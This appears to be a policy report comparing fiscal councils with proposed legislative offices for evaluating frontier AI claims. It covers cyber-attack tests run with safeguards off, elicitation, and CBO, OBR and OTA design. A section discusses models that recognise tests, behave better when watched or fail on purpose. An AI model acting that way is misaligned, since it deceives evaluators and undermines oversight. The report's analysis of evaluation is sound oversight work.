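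The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but it gave readers an impression of slower progress. Canada's defence department similarly gave decision-makers a fuller cost estimate for the F-35 than it gave Parliament. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but thinks the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

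A member of Congress could reasonably conclude from this evidence that AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's research, and that the company's August statement had understated the effect. The member could not tell whether the same was true of other developers, or how far the estimate applied to open-ended work. The member also could not check METR's reasons for expecting the acceleration to continue. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

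Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for its information. A subpoena could produce the missing evidence, but the majority party usually decides whether a committee issues one. The committee would also need staff who could interpret the data and keep it confidential.

### The UK institute's December report

On December 1, 2026, the UK institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built to test whether AI models could break into a well-secured system on their own. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. A private security firm helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness for models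 to find.

The institute tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, chief executive of the AI Security Institute, said his staff had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". Earlier in 2026, the institute had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on an easier simulated network. That model was the first to complete the whole attack, but it succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

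The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup mistake gave the models a head start. Switching off the safeguards was sensible if the aim was to measure what the models could do, since safeguards can fail and someone who stole a model might remove them. But it means the results do not show how the public versions would behave or how well the safeguards work.

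An MP could conclude that the newer models were much better at attacking networks than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that chance was unlikely to explain the difference. A model that succeeded only 78 per cent of the time would have about a one-in-20 chance of succeeding in all 12 runs. The MP could also conclude that the attacks were cheap, since 12 runs at the median cost come to about $2,000. The MP could not work out the odds of a successful attack on a real company with the public version of the model, because the test left out the safeguards and the defenders.

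A parliament considering its own testing office would have found the computing bill easier to meet than the need for skilled staff and developer access. Building Zero Energy took months of skilled work, and testing the models without their safeguards required OpenAI's cooperation.

The institute said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber capability. One way for a model to reach that level is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI defines the level itself, just as the Chancellor sets the rules that the OBR uses to judge the Chancellor's plans. Evaluating a model against this kind of standard can reveal whether the company has applied it honestly, but Parliament would still have to decide whether the standard was strict enough and what should follow when a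 model reached it.

The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra between November 10 and 13, before OpenAI released it. OpenAI gave the model its "Critical" rating at the launch, about two weeks before the institute's report came out, so MPs had the company's assessment before the government's. MPs could ask the science minister to have the test repeated with safeguards on and defenders present, but they could not order it themselves.

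## What makes a fiscal council effective

Independent AI evaluators are too new to compare across countries. Economists have compared fiscal councils for more than a decade, mainly to find out whether governments with a council make more realistic forecasts and keep to their own budget rules. They have paid less attention to why some councils survive political attacks, so the evidence on that comes from a handful of cases.

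### Optimistic forecasts in the euro area

*Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013) compares 17 European governments' budget balance forecasts with the actual balances, mostly between 1999 and 2011. On average, the forecasts were too optimistic by 0.5 per cent of GDP one year ahead, 1.3 per cent two years ahead and 2.4 per cent three years ahead.

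Countries that use the euro are supposed to keep their deficits below 3 per cent of GDP. Before the global financial crisis, euro governments only once forecast a deficit above this limit two years ahead, yet their countries exceeded it more often than countries outside the euro did. Governments already over the limit were especially hopeful. Their forecasts for the following year were over 1.7 per cent of GDP more optimistic than those of non-euro governments with similarly large deficits.

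Frankel and Schreger then looked at 15 EU countries, some of which had a council that published its own forecast of the budget balance. Among euro countries over the limit, governments with such a council made forecasts that were less optimistic by 2.7 per cent of GDP one year ahead and 2.8 per cent two years ahead. In an economy of €500 billion, the one-year difference would be €13.5 billion.

These effects are large, but the evidence for them is fragile. Frankel and Schreger report a reduction in bias of more than 2 per cent of GDP for euro countries. This is the difference between the councils' apparent effect inside the euro and outside it, where governments with a council were about 1 per cent of GDP *more* optimistic. Adding the two coefficients gives a net reduction in euro countries of about 1.3 per cent of GDP for forecasts one year ahead and 1.5 per cent for two years ahead, assuming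 a balanced budget and an economy on its long-term trend. The estimate for non-euro countries depends heavily on Britain, Denmark and Sweden, the only three of the 15 countries that never joined the euro. Frankel and Schreger also had to assume that any council publishing forecasts in 2010 had done so since it was founded.

### Features of the stronger councils

Xavier Debrun and Tidiane Kinda presented the first cross-country dataset of fiscal councils' features in *Strengthening Post-Crisis Fiscal Credibility* (2014). They found that countries with well-designed councils had stronger public finances and better forecasts. Kinda, quoted by the IMF (2015), named four features that mattered: operational independence from politics, a role in producing or publicly assessing budget forecasts, a strong presence in public debate, and explicit responsibility for monitoring fiscal rules.

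*Independent fiscal councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2019) used the 2016 edition of the IMF's dataset to study forecasting and the monitoring of fiscal rules. Countries with a council had more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts, and complied better with their rules. The paper called this evidence "tentative" because many councils were new and councils differed widely. Eichengreen and Gupta, in *The IMF's Advice on Fiscal Rules and Institutions*, add that the study did not test whether councils work equally well in countries with weaker administrations. They also review research on the EU, which found that councils improved the budget balance more if they were sufficiently independent and had existed long enough to gain experience and a reputation.

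The newest results come from the IMF's 2025 update. *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) scored each country's council out of three, with one point each for its tasks, independence and communication. *Fiscal Guardrails against High Debt and Looming Spending Pressures* (Acalin, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) compared such scores with budget outcomes in 140 countries from 2000 to 2023. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of strength, for either rules or councils, was associated with smaller surprises in the following year's budget, by an estimated 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of GDP for the deficit before interest and 0.6 to 2 per cent for debt.

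Acalin and colleagues also examined compliance with debt limits in 64 countries. Moving to a stronger council was associated with debt exceeding the limit by less, a reduction of about 1.5 per cent of the country's usual debt. For a country whose debt is usually 80 per cent of GDP, that is 1.2 per cent of GDP. Moving to a stronger debt rule was associated with a reduction four times as large, at 6 per cent of usual debt.

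These effects are much smaller than those Frankel and Schreger found, and Acalin and colleagues used a lenient test. They called a factor "robust" if its estimated effect was larger than the standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. This threshold is customary for their method, but chance alone would produce a result that strong about one time in three. Economists more often use a threshold that chance alone would meet about one time in 20.

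The scores also depend heavily on what is written in law, so Hungary's first council would probably have scored well shortly before it lost its staff. Alonso and colleagues acknowledge that it is often hard to tell whether a council that is independent in law is also independent in practice.

### Do councils create discipline or follow it?

Governments that already want to control borrowing may be the ones that create councils. If so, a country with a council could have better forecasts and lower deficits even if the council achieved nothing. Frankel and Schreger acknowledge that this may apply to their own results, because a country that values honest forecasts may be both less inclined to distort them and more inclined to set up a council.

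In 2013 the IMF warned that councils work only where policymakers already accept the case for fiscal discipline. Eichengreen and Gupta point out that the IMF did not consider the obvious implication that having a council may simply be a sign of this acceptance. They also found that 92 per cent of countries with a council have a numerical fiscal rule, and that the council came first in only 11 countries. Countries with strong councils also tend to have strong rules. Alonso and colleagues put the correlation at 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match. This makes it hard to separate the effect of a council from that of the rules, or of the political attitudes that produced both.

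None of these studies fully answers the objection. Frankel and Schreger adjusted for the state of each economy, the size of its deficit and shocks that hit every country in the same year. Their comparison of governments over the 3 per cent limit also helps, because those governments faced a similar temptation. But they did not adjust for lasting differences between countries, such as a tradition of cautious budgeting. Acalin and colleagues present their results as correlations.

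The EU has created better conditions for a test by making councils compulsory. In 2012, most members signed a treaty committing them to national budget rules with independent monitoring. A 2013 regulation requires euro countries to base their budgets on economic forecasts produced or endorsed by an independent body, and a 2024 reform made councils a requirement for every member. Poland, which had none, has promised to set one up. According to VoxEU, the treaty partly explains why the number of councils grew so quickly and why so many of them monitor forecasts and rules.

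If a government creates a council only because a treaty requires it, that doesn't show that the government wanted one. Comparing these countries before and after the treaty would partly answer the objection. But the treaty also tightened budget rules in the middle of a debt crisis, and each government kept considerable control over its council's staff and funding. Frankel and Schreger could not make this comparison because their data end in 2011.

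### The estimate of £37–55 billion a year

The largest estimate of the value of independent scrutiny comes from the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank. In *The OBR*, Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026) cite research finding that effective fiscal rules with an independent monitor lower a government's borrowing costs by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points. They multiply this by Britain's gross government debt, about £3.1 trillion, to estimate a saving of £37–55 billion a year.

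The range matches the main result of *Fiscal Rules and Government Financing Costs* (Afonso and Jalles, 2019), which covers 53 countries between 1980 and 2016. But that result measures the effect of fiscal rules, with or without a council. Afonso and Jalles found separately that independent monitoring lowers borrowing costs. They also found that rules reduced costs in the more fiscally responsible countries, which is a further reason to suspect that investors were partly rewarding habits these countries already had.

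Britain had strict fiscal rules before it had the OBR. From 1997 to 2008 its "golden rule" allowed the government to borrow only for investment, and Frankel and Schreger's index ranks this as the strongest budget-balance rule in their sample. The OBR contributed only what independent monitoring added to such rules, which may be a small part of the total. The calculation also applies the lower interest rate to all existing debt, although the government would benefit only gradually as it replaced old bonds. The £37–55 billion is therefore a rough value for the whole system of rules and monitoring after many years, and is a poor guide to what Britain would lose without the OBR.

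### Seven bodies compared

None of the statistical studies discussed here measures which legal protections help a council survive. The table compares six fiscal councils and the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It relies on Curtice and colleagues for the size of the Dutch council's staff and the source of the OBR's budget.

| | US CBO | Canada's budget officer | UK OBR | Dutch CPB | Australia's budget office | Hungary's first council | US OTA |
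|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Congress | Parliament | Separate public body | Economics ministry | Parliament | Separate public body | Congress |
| Appointment and removal | Congressional leaders appoint for four years; either chamber can dismiss | Cabinet appoints for seven years with both chambers' approval; removal for cause | Chancellor appoints; MPs can veto appointment or dismissal | Government appoints one director | Presiding officers appoint, with a committee's approval | Parliament elected members for nine years; removal for cause | Two-party board appointed for up to six years and could dismiss |
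| Funding | Annual vote | C$7.87 million a year | Three-year settlement from the Treasury's allocation | Through the ministry | Competes with other public bodies | Parliament's annual budget | Annual vote |
| Staff | About 270 | About 40 | About 50 | About three times the OBR's | 25 analysts | Several dozen analysts | About 200, with contractors |
| Access right | Federal agencies' data | Departments and state companies, with large exceptions | Government information it reasonably needs | Works inside government | Departments supply data in confidence | All public bodies, within two weeks | Executive departments; subpoenas by board vote |
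| Procedural hook | Estimate for nearly every bill a committee approves | None | Official forecast | Government must use its economic forecasts | Compulsory report after elections | Duty to assess the budget and bills | None |
| Who may request work | Mainly committees | Members and committees | The Treasury | Parties, before elections | Any member | Mostly set by law | Committee chairs and the board |
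| Worst failure | Intruders in its systems, 2025 | 51 days unable to publish, 2026 | Budget forecast online early, 2025 | Parties adjusted plans to improve their ratings | Underestimated the cost of carrying out Labor's promises, 2022 | Underestimated the 2010 budget gap, then lost its staff | Lost its funding, 1995 |

### Which protections held

Any ranking of protections is based on these seven bodies and a few others, such as Sweden's council. They are well documented partly because they were prominent or got into trouble, and a larger sample might change the ranking.

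The councils that did best had support beyond the majority that founded them. In 2017 about half of the House majority voted against abolishing CBO's cost-estimating division. Sweden's finance minister gave up his campaign against the council when his government could not count on a majority, and Australian governments of both main parties have increased their budget office's funding. This evidence is partly circular, because any council that survives must have had enough support. But a council's designers can influence how much support it gets, for example by having it serve every member, as Australia's office does, rather than mainly committee leaders, as OTA did.

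Procedural hooks, the rules or customs that make a council's work a step in budgeting or lawmaking, come second. CBO and OTA had similarly weak legal protection, since both relied on annual funding and their directors could be removed without a stated reason. Congress closed only OTA, whose reports it did not need in order to pass a law. But a hook can protect an office without protecting its findings, as the Senate's change of baseline in 2025 showed. Ministers can also bypass a hook that depends on custom, as Britain's Chancellor did in 2022.

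Fiscal councils' rights of access to government information were only partly effective. They worked best where withholding information would hurt the government itself, as at the British Treasury. In Canada, the fiscal council obtained missing data in 2025 by reporting departments to Parliament, but the data came too late for a timely analysis.

Long terms and restrictions on dismissal had the weakest record of protecting councils. Hungary's council members had nine-year terms, but the new majority changed the law. CBO's director has almost no protection from dismissal, yet neither chamber has ever dismissed one. The Canadian cabinet could dismiss Kevin Page at any time, but he completed his term even after contradicting ministers over fighter jets. Such protections may still be useful, because they may well deter a government that would be embarrassed to change the law, and this deterrence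 would leave little evidence.

Vacancy rules are hard to rank because they deal with delay more than open attack, but they show most clearly how the wording of a law affects a council. In March 2026, the OBR could publish without a chair, but Canada's office could not publish without its officer.

Guaranteed funding remains largely untested. Hungary's council and OTA both lost their money through ordinary budget votes, but neither had a funding guarantee.

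### Influence on debate and on decisions

*Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma and Debrun, 2016) models how a council could reduce deficits without any power over the budget. If voters cannot tell good fiscal policy from bad, a government gains little from restraint. A council that helps voters judge policy brings the government's interests closer to theirs.

Some statistical evidence suggests that councils affect political debate. Acalin and colleagues measured the share of party manifestos devoted to cutting deficits or limiting spending. Between 1990–2009 and 2010–22, this share fell on average in countries without fiscal rules or councils. In countries with more effective councils it fell less or rose, a difference of about 0.7 percentage points. This is again a correlation, and parties may not keep their promises of restraint.

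Evidence about governments' fiscal decisions is less encouraging. Alonso and colleagues found that countries with fiscal rules exceeded their deficit limits 47 per cent of the time between 2004 and 2024, although some had lawfully suspended the rules in a crisis. Britain has had eight sets of fiscal rules since 2010. The Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *The UK's fiscal framework* (2025) quotes Tom Josephs, one of the OBR's leaders, who told peers that successive governments had aimed to reduce debt but it had kept "ratcheting up". Governments since the pandemic had also planned to cut borrowing, but it stayed at around 5 per cent of GDP.

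Josephs thought the OBR's greatest contribution was transparency. Lord Turnbull, a member of the committee, replied that giving governments good information does not mean they will make sustainable decisions. The British figures partly support him, but nobody knows how much governments would have borrowed without the OBR.

A formal role in decisions also has drawbacks for a council. Lydia Prieg, chief economist at the New Economics Foundation, another think tank, told MPs in the Treasury Committee's *The OBR* (2026) that writing the official forecast makes the OBR cautious about changing its model. It looks for very strong evidence first, which she thought had hurt its forecasts four or five years ahead. She would return the official forecast to the government and have a larger committee criticise it, with members free to disagree in public. Josephs defended the existing role because it gives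 the OBR information that councils commenting "from the sidelines" do not get. Prieg's committee would need a stronger right of access to information than most councils have, because the Treasury could prepare a Budget without its help.

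## How checking an AI claim differs from checking a budget

When a fiscal council costs a written proposal, its estimate is a sum of money that anyone can later compare with what happened. Evaluators checking a claim about an AI model have to infer what the model would do outside the test.

| Stage | Costing a bill | Evaluating a claim about a model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The text of the bill | A claim, often loosely worded |
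| Basis for comparison | The baseline of existing policy | A set of tasks, and how people manage them without the model |
| Method | Estimating how people will respond | Elicitation, then measurement |
| Result | A sum of money | A score or success rate |
| Later check | Actual spending and revenue | Real-world use, which may never settle the question |

### From a claim to an inference

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates the cost of a bill as written, but an evaluator checking an AI claim has no such text to work from. If a developer tells a parliamentary committee that its model cannot help an amateur break into a hospital's computers, the claim might cover only the public version of the model, with its safeguards, or also a copy that someone has stolen and altered. The evaluator has to decide which, and a developer who dislikes the result can reply that it meant something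 else. Agreeing on the wording with the developer before testing would help.

The evaluator then has to choose tasks, such as having volunteers attack a simulated hospital network. The network may be easier to attack than a real one or resemble exercises in the model's training data. The evaluator also needs an equivalent of the baseline, which is how well volunteers do without the model. If five in 100 get in using only a search engine and 15 in 100 with the model's help, the model accounts for ten of the 15 successes.

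A model's test score can depend heavily on elicitation, the effort made to draw out its full ability through tools, prompting, computing budget or further training. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules by playing. MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software for connecting models to the games. R&D World reports that the same model scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own software, which preserved its hidden reasoning from one call to the next. A legislator worried about misuse should probably pay more attention to the higher score, because a determined attacker would also look for the best set-up.

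An evaluator can easily count break-ins, but grading the quality of legal or medical advice is harder because graders may disagree.

The last step is to infer from the test what will happen in the world. If no amateur breaks into a hospital in the following year, the developer may have been right, but the safeguards may have worked or nobody may have tried. Fiscal councils have a milder version of this problem, since actual spending reflects much more than one bill. But they can calculate their average error over many years of forecasts, as CBO does, while AI evaluators do not yet have a comparable record.

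### Why a failed test is weak evidence

Suppose a model would break into a simulated network in two of every 100 attempts. An evaluator who lets it try 20 times has a 67 per cent chance of seeing no successes. A criminal who lets it try 200 times has a 98 per cent chance of at least one success. After 20 failures, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident only that the true success rate is below about 14 per cent, which is not very reassuring if attempts take little money or effort.

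These figures also hold only if the evaluator equipped the model as well as the criminal would. Suppose that the evaluator's software cut off long error messages, and that fixing this would raise the success rate from 2 to 30 per cent. A thousand more attempts with the faulty software would measure the 2 per cent rate more precisely but not reveal that the model could reach 30 per cent.

When an evaluator tests whether an AI model can do something, a single success is much stronger evidence than a single failure. If the model breaks into a computer system once, and the evaluator has checked that no password was left exposed, the model can do it. Tests of ability therefore tend to underestimate what a model can do, whereas a budget costing can easily be wrong in either direction.

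A model's failure on a test is more informative if the evaluator reports the number of attempts, the tools and the computing power allowed, and shows that extra effort had stopped improving the results. Even then, a legislative AI evaluation office should say that the model failed under those conditions, not that it lacks the ability.

### Companies hold the evidence

Fiscal councils mostly need information from their own governments, over which legislatures have some authority. AI evaluators need information from developers, which are private companies and, for most parliaments, foreign ones. Even an evaluator with unusual access may be unable to publish its best evidence, as METR found at Anthropic.

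But legislatures can change the law. The European Commission already has legal powers to demand documents and access to models, and evaluators need no permission to test a model that anyone can download. Governments sometimes withhold information too, as Canada's budget officers discovered. A harder problem may be that a developer can keep its most capable model for internal use, whereas a government must eventually present its budget to the legislature.

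### No unit like money

A legislature can add the cost of school meals to the cost of fighter jets and compare the total with tax revenue, because all three are measured in money. AI test scores can't be added up in this way, and two scores with the same name can measure different things. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, an early version of its announcement listed the model's hallucination rate, a measure of how often a model makes things up, as 4.2 per cent. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) used archived copies to show that OpenAI had changed the figure to 2 per cent about three hours later. The rate for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also fell, from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available models performed. That may be true, but a legislator would need to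 know how the calculation had changed to judge which figure was better.

Even estimates in dollars depend on the method used. CBO got very different costs for the same federal loans by valuing the risk in two ways. AI evaluators can also report results in units that legislators already understand, such as hours of work, success rates and the cost of a successful attack. These units do not show how much risk is worth accepting for a given benefit, but CBO also leaves that kind of decision to Congress.

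### Results age within months

The ARC Prize foundation released the ARC-AGI-3 test in March 2026, according to Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026). At launch, every frontier model the foundation tested scored below 1 per cent. GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize admits that it had expected people to keep solving the test's games in fewer moves than AI models. Astra matched and then surpassed human efficiency. If a parliament had been told in April that models could hardly play these games, the advice would have been accurate at the time but badly out of date by the autumn.

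Economic forecasts also go out of date, and fiscal councils deal with this by publishing new ones. An AI evaluation office could repeat its tests, date its findings and report how fast scores were rising. It would have a harder time planning this work, because developers release models when they choose, whereas budgets follow a calendar. Findings that models cannot do something need rechecking most often. If a model has broken into a well-secured network, by contrast, that finding remains true of that model, and its successors can usually do at least as much.

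### Some findings are dangerous to publish

A fiscal council's analysis may embarrass a minister or move markets, but it does not show anyone how to do harm. An AI evaluation might do so if it describes in detail how a model helped with a biological weapon. A report on how to get around a model's safeguards could also be dangerous until the developer fixes the weakness.

Fiscal councils already keep some information confidential. CBO protects personal records, and the OBR keeps its forecasts private until the Budget. An AI evaluation office could publish its conclusions and show the dangerous details only to legislators or reviewers with security clearance. The UK institute's December results gave success rates, times and costs, which are useful to an MP but do not explain how to carry out an attack.

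A Budget forecast normally becomes public within hours of the Chancellor starting to speak, and outside economists can then look for mistakes. When an AI model is tested for its ability to help make weapons, some details might have to stay secret permanently. The office would therefore need reviewers who had no part in the original work and could see all of it.

### Experts are scarce, and they disagree

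Fiscal councils recruit economists, who can also work in universities, central banks and finance ministries. People who can test frontier models can often earn far more at the companies whose models they would test. *Rewiring the state* (2026), Beyond the Vote's summary of a report by British MPs, describes a pay gap across the government's digital workforce, where contractors earned three times as much as civil servants. Laura Gilbert, who used to lead the government's Incubator for AI, told the MPs that salaries must be high enough that people "do not feel stupid for taking the job". She also discussed "tour of duty" schemes, in which specialists spend a limited time in government.

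Short-term appointments would bring in people with recent experience, although some would expect to return to a developer afterwards. An office could also keep its own staff small and have them check other evaluators' methods, much as the OBR checks costings that departments have drafted. Either way, it would need people with good judgement about research, which is hard to measure.

For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had an AI model write proposals for AI safety research. Joren and Benton work at Anthropic, and Baig took part in its fellowship programme. They asked experienced researchers to score the proposals from one to five. The researchers first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread a proposal.

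Estimated agreement between researchers was 53 per cent before the discussions and rose afterwards to 68 per cent for preferences they held with strong confidence. For the final test, Baig and colleagues used only these confident preferences and kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart. Even on these clearer cases, they estimated that researchers agreed with the preferred answer only 77 per cent of the time. A more common measure of agreement gave 83 per cent, but it covered only 50 of the pairs.

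AI models did worse. The best one in August 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Almost all the models' results were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Each model's margin of error was about ten percentage points, so the results are also weak evidence of which model was best. Fable 5 reached 69 per cent on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions, so Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

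The poor results may partly reflect a test that failed to draw out the best performance. A commenter on a LessWrong forum post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought the best model had used little computing and had no web search. The researchers and the model might both do better with more time. The test also measures agreement with experts, not whether the preferred research would have succeeded, whereas people can eventually compare a budget forecast with the actual budget.

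Experts may still be better than AI models at judging when their own predictions are reliable. *SciPredict* tested how well human experts and AI models could predict the results of scientific experiments. Overall, the experts were right about 20 per cent of the time, and the models between 14 and 26 per cent. But the experts were right about 5 per cent of the time on questions they considered infeasible to predict, and about 80 per cent of the time on those they considered most feasible. The models were right only about 20 per cent of the time even when they reported very high confidence.

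A legislature that asks whether a developer's safety research is good enough should expect experts to disagree. The office could ask several of them to judge the research separately and then discuss it. It could publish any remaining disagreements and how confident each expert was.

### Models may behave differently when tested

An AI model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use, whereas a bill stays the same while an analyst costs it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, covers cases in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and advised readers to consider its findings on whether the model could tell it was being tested.

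Fiscal councils also deal with people who know they are being assessed. Some Dutch parties, for example, adjusted their plans to change the direction of an arrow in CPB's assessment. CPB can at least read the measures a party submits, but an AI evaluator may not be able to tell from a model's good behaviour during a test whether it would behave the same way elsewhere.

A model may act differently when it detects that it is being tested, which is a bigger problem for checking claims about behaviour than claims about ability. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can do so, whether or not it detected the simulation. A failure is weaker evidence, because the model could have failed deliberately. The best check on claims about behaviour is probably to compare test results with records of what the model did after release. This would resemble a fiscal council's review of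 its old forecasts, but the evaluator would need the developer's records.

### The £45 billion claim

In January 2025, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* estimated that full use of digital technology, including AI, could bring public services more than £45 billion a year in savings and productivity benefits. The government said in a press release that services were "missing out" on this money, which was more than enough to run every primary school in the country for a year.

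The government gave a breakdown when a member of the House of Lords asked for its method. Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025) reproduces the answer: £36 billion from automating routine tasks, £4 billion from moving services online and £6 billion from reducing fraud. The parts add up to £46 billion, presumably because of rounding. The government said a "sizable proportion" would be cashable, meaning that departments could spend less, but it did not specify the proportion or how much it would have to invest first.

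A minister's letter to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in April 2025 gave more detail. According to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*, officials had scaled up an analysis of central government, the health service and the police to cover the whole public sector. The £36 billion was the low end of a range for the maximum potential benefit, which went up to £72 billion. The savings had no target date. Gilbert told the committee that the method was "perfectly good" but the result was also "a guess". She doubted that anyone would ever be able to say, "We've done the £45bn".

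Unlike a costing, the estimate had no specific policy, no full account of the costs and no date on which to check it. The Treasury did not include it in the June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets. The review instead required every department to find savings of at least 5 per cent by 2028–29. A Treasury minister called the estimate "a long-term estimate of the potential benefits" in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025).

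The baseline was also weak. In September 2025 the National Audit Office found that some departments did not know in detail where outdated systems and poor data were raising their costs (*Government urged to improve cost data to help boost public service productivity*). In October 2026 the government said its financial systems could not produce annual figures for digital spending across departments (UK Parliament, *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation*, 2026). Without such figures, it will be hard to tell how much any savings cost to achieve.

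MPs also questioned the evidence that AI saves time. The Cabinet Office had told the Public Accounts Committee about research in which AI saved each person 26 minutes a day. In the House of Commons' *AI efficiencies* (2026), a letter sent that March, the committee's chair called the figure "curiously specific" and presumed that workers had reported the savings themselves. He asked whether the benefits would exceed the cost of licences, training and security.

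A rough calculation shows why it matters how minutes saved are converted into money. Twenty-six minutes is about 6 per cent of a seven-and-a-half-hour day. The public sector spends £260 billion a year on staff, according to the National Audit Office's *Effective government workforce planning is key*. If every employee saved that much time, and departments turned all of it into lower spending, the saving would be about £15 billion. This does not disprove the £36 billion estimate, because that came from a separate analysis and newer AI tools may save more time. But some jobs have few tasks that AI can automate, and a nurse who finishes her paperwork early will usually see another patient, which is valuable but does not reduce the wage bill.

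In June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* listed the "supposed" £45 billion under the heading "Hype". The committee said such projections undermined the government's credibility and demoralised civil servants. A month later the auditor took a more practical line, calling for better workforce planning to help secure the savings, according to Dunton's *Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to ‘up their game’* (2026).

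MPs and auditors found most of these weaknesses by asking ordinary questions about costs, dates and methods. A fiscal council could have asked the same questions, and none of them required testing an AI model. Technical staff would have been useful for checking whether current AI tools can do the routine work in question to an acceptable standard, which remains largely unexamined. They could give the tools a sample of real cases from several services, compare the results with those of experienced staff and measure the time spent correcting mistakes.

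The government had also said that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked for the evidence. The minister replied, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the figure came from a 2023 report commissioned by Google, which sells AI. The government's own, more recent estimate was £55–140 billion in 2030, with a central figure of £120 billion, and the minister called these estimates "hugely uncertain". The central figure was less than a third of the £400 billion, though the two reports may not have measured exactly the same thing.

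## Models for a legislature's own AI evaluators, tested against the record

A legislature that wants its own staff to check claims about frontier AI could create a new technology office, expand a team in its audit office, or widen its budget office's mandate. It could also rely on an executive body that reports to it, or set up a small unit that hires outside testers and reviews their work. Most of the detailed proposals are American, and Congress could adopt several at once.

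The Congressional Capacity and Technology Office, or C-TECH, sounds similar, but its staff would train members and their aides to use approved AI tools, as Wilson explains in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The POPVOX Foundation, a nonpartisan nonprofit, asked a House subcommittee for $1 million to start the office with six staff. An aide who uses a model every day may ask a developer better questions, but still could not tell whether the developer's safety tests were sound.

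### A new technology office

On October 29, 2026, the California Democrat Mark Takano introduced a bill to revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) as the Congressional Office of Technology. Three other Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte, joined him. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks. It could also employ scientists and engineers on leave from universities, research groups or companies for up to a year. The bill specifies no funding.

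Takano's previous attempt, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), tried to broaden the old office's narrow base of support. Any member could have requested an assessment, although the board would still have reviewed the request. Staff could have briefed members and helped them draft bills without going through the board. The office would have had to publish its completed findings and, as far as practicable, carry out equal numbers of assessments for each party. That last rule would have protected the minority, but it could have left useful work undone if one party submitted 12 good requests and the other only four.

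The office's other powers come from the U.S. Congress' *Technology Assessment Act of 1972*. A deputy takes over automatically when the director's post is empty, so the office would avoid the vacancy problem that silenced Canada's budget office. Federal agencies may lend it staff, so it could borrow testers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But the office may also accept unpaid help and gifts of property, and the Act does not forbid it to take free computing power or an employee's time from a developer. Such gifts would create conflicts of interest, as would engineers on a year's leave from a developer, so the office would need its own rules on these conflicts.

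The 2023 bill left in place the 1972 ban on running test facilities, so the office would still have had to hire outside testers.

Supporters argue that Congress depends on the people it is supposed to check. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* (2026), think tanks and academics who disagree about how to regulate AI told congressional leaders that Congress needs its own experts to judge, among other things, whether safety evaluations are reliable. In the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), Kate Kohn gives the example of a draft bill that lobbyists for AI companies were circulating. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Technical staff could tell members that a test may show what a model can do but will rarely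 show that harm is imminent, so the government could almost never use the power.

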